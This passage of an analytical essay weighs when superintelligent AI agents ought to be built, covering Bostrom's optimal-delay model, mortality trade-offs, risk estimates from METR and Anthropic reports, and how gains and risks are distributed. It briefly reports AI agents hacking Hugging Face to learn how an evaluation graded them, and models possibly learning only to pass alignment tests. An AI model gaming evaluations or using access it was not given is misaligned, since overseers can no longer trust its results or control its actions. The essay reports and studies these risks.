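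When he lets people choose the date, he usually finds that they should wait briefly. The best delay is mostly under ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. It is longest when safety improves at a moderate to slow pace, because a short wait is enough if safety improves quickly, and waiting gains little if it hardly improves.

He also expects safety research to go fastest just after the first fully capable system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore prefers to build it quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. Confinement would instead stop people from building the system at all. Which plan is safer depends on whether researchers can study such a system without it escaping, someone stealing it, or a company releasing it early.

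Narrow tools could change Bostrom's answer. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people would live to see it. Specialised AI could produce that breakthrough, but he thinks systems short of full AGI are unlikely to reduce mortality greatly in a short time, because new treatments have to get through trials and then reach patients. Yet his basic model lets mortality drop as soon as superintelligence arrives. Adding a 20-year wait for the treatments would lower his 97% threshold only to about 95%, but it would remove much of the contrast he draws between specialised AI and superintelligence.

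Slow trials do not reduce the deaths caused by a delay, either. If cures take ten years to reach patients after agents arrive, a one-year ban postpones them to the eleventh year, and another year's patients die. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If agents would eventually prevent all of those deaths and tools none, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. If agents would prevent only an additional tenth of all deaths beyond those prevented by tools, the required reduction would be 0.075 points, less than the allowance for lost income.

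These calculations count only people who are alive now. A preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that Bostrom had planned a second analysis that included future generations, and that other important factors affect which date would be best overall. In the paper's discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reply that appears to be his says he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. Others objected more strongly. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

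Whether a delay is justified can depend on whether future people count. Suppose a ten-year delay lowers the risk of extinction by five percentage points, and agents would have prevented every death in those ten years. The delay then leads to about 620 million deaths. If only the 8.3 billion people now alive count, it saves 5% of them in expectation, or about 415 million, which is too few to justify it. If the 13 billion or so people who will be born over the next century at the current rate also count, it saves more than a billion lives in expectation, well above the number lost.

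Concern for future generations supports a long delay much better than a permanent ban. People born in 2300 would lose little if agents arrived in 2060 instead of 2035, but a great deal if agents never arrived. A pause that went badly could still harm them. Bostrom warns that secret projects might continue, and that chips and algorithms might keep improving so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.

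### How likely is a catastrophe?

Nobody can measure the p in the formula, and recent evidence concerns today's systems more than the agents that confinement would forbid. The most careful public assessments come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across all their behaviour. But the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

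In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

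In deciding whether to confine AI, the reason for a low risk rating matters more than the rating itself. If models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, the rating stops being reassuring as they improve, and general agents that can do most human work would be much more capable than the models assessed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second assessment published in November, also found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

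Estimates for the longer term are much higher and rest on judgement. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill others. Acemoglu and Lensman's example uses 20%, double the median of about 10% that they take from a now very old 2022 survey of AI experts.

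In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says the science of losing control of AI is at an early stage, with no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine its overseers. Companies report results from alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on them. She thinks it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk, even for the next few months.

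Recent incidents show that agents sometimes do serious things nobody asked for, though this is still far from a catastrophe. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Many safety researchers see this as a failure of alignment that will get harder to fix as agents improve. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) looks for a middle ground between that view and the one common in cybersecurity. People have changed their views in different directions in response to the same incidents, so the incidents can't establish a precise value for p.

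Some informed people put the risk with agents at 10% and others at 1%, and the evidence does not rule out either, so a range is more useful here than a best guess. Suppose that confinement would halve the risk and that γ = 2. If the risk with agents is 10%, a permanent ban is worthwhile unless agents would make people more than 1.5 times as rich as tools would, or much healthier. If the risk is 1%, the ban is worthwhile only if agents would make people less than about 3% richer than tools would.

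The uncertainty matters less for a short pause. Someone who believes the risk is 1% could still support a one-year delay that cut it to 0.8%, if agents offered little extra medical benefit. If the risk were 10%, a one-year delay that cut it to 9% would be worthwhile even if agents could prevent most deaths.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

The break-even risk varies widely around the average, depending on how much a person already consumes. At γ = 2, someone with average consumption should accept up to an 11% risk to become 3.6 times richer. A person with half the average should accept up to 22%, and a person with twice the average only 5%. Jones draws the same conclusion about poor and rich countries, since extra income matters more to people who have little.

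Age and health divide people in a similar way. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. A patient with a year to live loses little if agents turn out to be fatal, but may die without a cure if they arrive two years late. A healthy child can wait for safer systems and still live long enough to benefit from them.

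But the poor should accept more risk only if they would share in the gains. If ten people with equal incomes all become 3.6 times richer, the break-even risk at γ = 2 is 11%. If one of them owns the agents and becomes 27 times richer while the other nine gain nothing, average income rises just as much, but the break-even risk is only 1.6%. The nine should refuse any added risk. Taxes or shared ownership can therefore change the acceptable risk as much as better technology can.

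A catastrophe would reach every country, but most of the early profits would go to the few that own the companies and data centres, and nothing obliges them to share with the rest. The governments best placed to permit agents therefore have the most to gain from permitting them too early. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept more risk. For example, an elderly head of government or company founder who hopes to live for centuries might rationally choose a risk that their own grandchildren would reject.
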